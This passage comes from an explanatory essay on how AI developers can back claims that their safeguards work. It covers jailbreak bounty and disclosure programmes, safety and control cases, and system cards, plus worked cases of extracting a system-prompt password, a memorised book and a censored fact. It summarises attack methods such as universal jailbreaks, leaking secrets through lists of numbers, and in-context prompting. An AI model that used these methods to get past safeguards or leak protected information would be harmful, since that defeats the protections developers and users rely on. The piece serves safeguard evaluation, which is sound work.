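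The developer must also avoid fitting the defence to its testers. If it trains the model on every attack the testers write, their later attacks may fail only because the model has learned to recognise their style. Clymer and colleagues would let the developer use the testers' attacks only for the same regular fixes it makes for customers.

Someone must then decide which attempts succeeded. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) criticize AI companies for grading reports themselves, often by unpublished rules. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to grade strictly. Barton-Cooper also says he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with screenshots of very dangerous answers, and received only an automated reply.

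OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants can't publish what they find without permission. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement, and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave work for organisations that study AI safety and would benefit from better reporting, but the restrictions they describe appear in the companies' own terms. While these restrictions apply, a lack of published successes is weak evidence that nobody has succeeded.

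Running a reward programme is not evidence of safety either. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have made this point. They advise companies to define clearly what counts as success, deal with known weaknesses before the programme opens, and make reports easy to reproduce.

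Reproducible reports also help the developer retest a system after a change. A new model version, system prompt, filter or tool can make an old attack fail and a new one work. The developer should repeat the old attacks, which takes little effort, and also give testers time to look for new ones. Even an unchanged system can become less secure, because outsiders keep inventing and sharing attacks.

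### Safety cases

Engineers in other fields already make this kind of argument with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of the term from a British military standard. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has four parts: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they apply.

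*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes two kinds of case against misuse. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model doesn't have the dangerous ability or knowledge. In a *control* case, the developer accepts that it does and argues that safeguards keep people from using it. A developer can't make an inability case for a password in the model's context.

Clymer and colleagues wrote a detailed control case for an imaginary company whose model could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The company doesn't claim that jailbreaks are impossible. It claims that the model, with its safeguards, adds less than a set amount to the expected harm. The amateurs in question have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The argument has four stages:

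1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered.
2. Paid testers try to get the answers, and the company records how many each tester gets in a given time. It doesn't ban testers for suspicious requests, but adds the time that a banned attacker would need to get a new account.
3. A mathematical model converts this delay into an estimate of risk.
4. Testing continues after release. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the company improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

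The mathematical model represents safeguards as added time. Suppose a harmful project needs 100 answers and takes 20 days at five answers a day. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, an attacker needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. The safeguards then stop anyone willing to spend 20 days on the project but not 50.

The company also has to plan for a sudden failure. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that appears after release and makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because amateurs would still need time to carry out their plans. Responding within a month would therefore be fast enough. They call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs, so the three-month figure only illustrates the method.

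Nasr and colleagues would not count a delay of this kind as real security. They argue that a defence someone can break in a day with ordinary hardware lacks the strength people expect of encryption. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes. A few weeks' delay can stop an amateur who needs 100 answers, but once a secret is out, restricting access a month later doesn't make it secret again. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause great harm.

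The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, gives developers more general guidance. It recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what assumptions this involves.
2. List all the safeguards, including those that control who can use the system and those that keep the protection working over time.
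3. Collect evidence of how well they work, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular retests.
5. Explain in writing why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and preferably let outsiders review the explanation.

A developer who follows these steps will have specified most of what a confidentiality claim needs. But the guidance sets no pass mark, so two companies could follow it with equally good evidence and disagree about whether their systems are safe enough.

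### What developers have claimed

Developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, describing its abilities and the safety tests they ran. Two cards from early 2025, which Clymer and colleagues quote, focused mainly on ability. In the card for its deep research tool, OpenAI reported that some tests put its models close to the company's high-risk threshold. In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter protections, called ASL-3. Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025. After that, it could not rely only on arguing that its newest model lacked dangerous abilities, and had to show that the safeguards worked.

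OpenAI's safety framework requires a Safeguards Report for this purpose. According to the passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the report lists the ways a release could cause severe harm, matches each with safeguards, and details how well they work. An OpenAI advisory group then assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Under the framework, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system with weaker safeguards, OpenAI promises to stay more protective than that competitor, so its standard depends partly on other companies.

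This claim concerns severe harm, so a system could satisfy it even if people regularly extracted its system prompt. OpenAI's report corresponds fairly closely to the AI Security Institute's second and third steps. The main difference is that an OpenAI group makes the final judgement.

Anthropic's 2026 results for its classifiers are more specific than most, because the researchers stated how many forbidden questions there were, how detailed an answer had to be and how long the attackers tried. But the results are still a report of failed attempts to find a method that gets the model to answer all the questions, not just one.

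Events in 2026 also gave developers reason to be careful about claiming that no prompt works. In February the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks, which was reportedly narrow.

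Outside reviewers also had reservations about the testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, which gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. That grade indicates uneven testing quality and little input from outsiders.

### A password in a system prompt

Suppose a company puts a random twenty-character password in a chatbot's system prompt and tells the model to protect it. The company could specify an attacker who sees only text, has 10,000 attempts and knows how the defence works. Success would mean getting the password in any form, including encoded or as a list of hints. The claim could cover a short period, because the company can change the password every week and make earlier leaks worthless.

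Direct requests are a poor test of whether a model can keep a secret. Fairoze and colleagues recorded 160 refusals, which would put the success rate of direct requests below about 2%, yet most of the same models leaked their secrets through lists of numbers. A long random password is harder to extract, but the developer would still need to test for leaks in ordinary answers. It could swap the password for another and train a program to tell the two sets of replies apart.

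A careful company could spend months on such tests and still have only a limit on certain kinds of attack. It would do better to keep the password in a separate program, as in the example of the shop's chatbot. It could then make a claim about every prompt by checking an ordinary program, which is far easier.

### A memorised book

A developer who claims that nobody can extract a certain book has some advantages. The developer can compare replies with the text automatically and calculate the probability of a passage instead of waiting for it to appear. *The Great Gatsby* can serve as a positive control because Ahmed and colleagues extracted almost all of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developer can also test a novel published after training, where any apparent extraction would suggest a mistake in the scoring.

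The attacker probably has the opening of the book and may have all of it. The developer therefore has to say how much of the text an attacker may supply, or else repeating a chapter from the prompt would count as extraction. The developer also has to say how long a reproduced passage must be to count, because a model that never produces ten pages in a row may still produce many separate paragraphs.

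Here a developer can make a claim about every prompt if the claim is narrow enough. For example, a simple program could check every reply and block any that contains fifty consecutive words from the book. If the program works and no product bypasses it, no prompt can produce a reply with such a passage. But an attacker can still ask for forty words at a time, or for a translation. This guarantee might satisfy a publisher who worries about customers reading the book for free. It would not show that the weights contain no copy, which a court might care about more. To claim that, the developer would have to keep both the book and long quotations from it on other websites out of the training data.

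### A fact that training has suppressed

The claim that no prompt works is often already false for facts that a developer has trained a model to refuse to state or to deny. Casademunt and colleagues got DeepSeek-R1 to state 92% of their listed facts about censored topics over ten replies, just by putting unrelated examples in the prompt. The claim also offers little protection for an open model like this one, because anyone can retrain the model or edit its weights.

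The developer of a closed model could add a classifier and hire testers, then claim that extraction is difficult or rare. The claim would have to cover the model's other sources of information, since a chatbot with web search can look the fact up. The developer would also have to specify whether extraction requires the attacker to recognise the true answer, which is harder for a private person's diagnosis than for a public event.

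To show that the output doesn't depend on the fact, the developer would have to compare separately trained models, or show that the fact was never in the training data and that nothing else there implies it. This may be possible for one obscure detail. But a widely reported event appears in thousands of documents and can be inferred from many other facts, so the developer can usually claim only that ordinary questions seldom reveal it.
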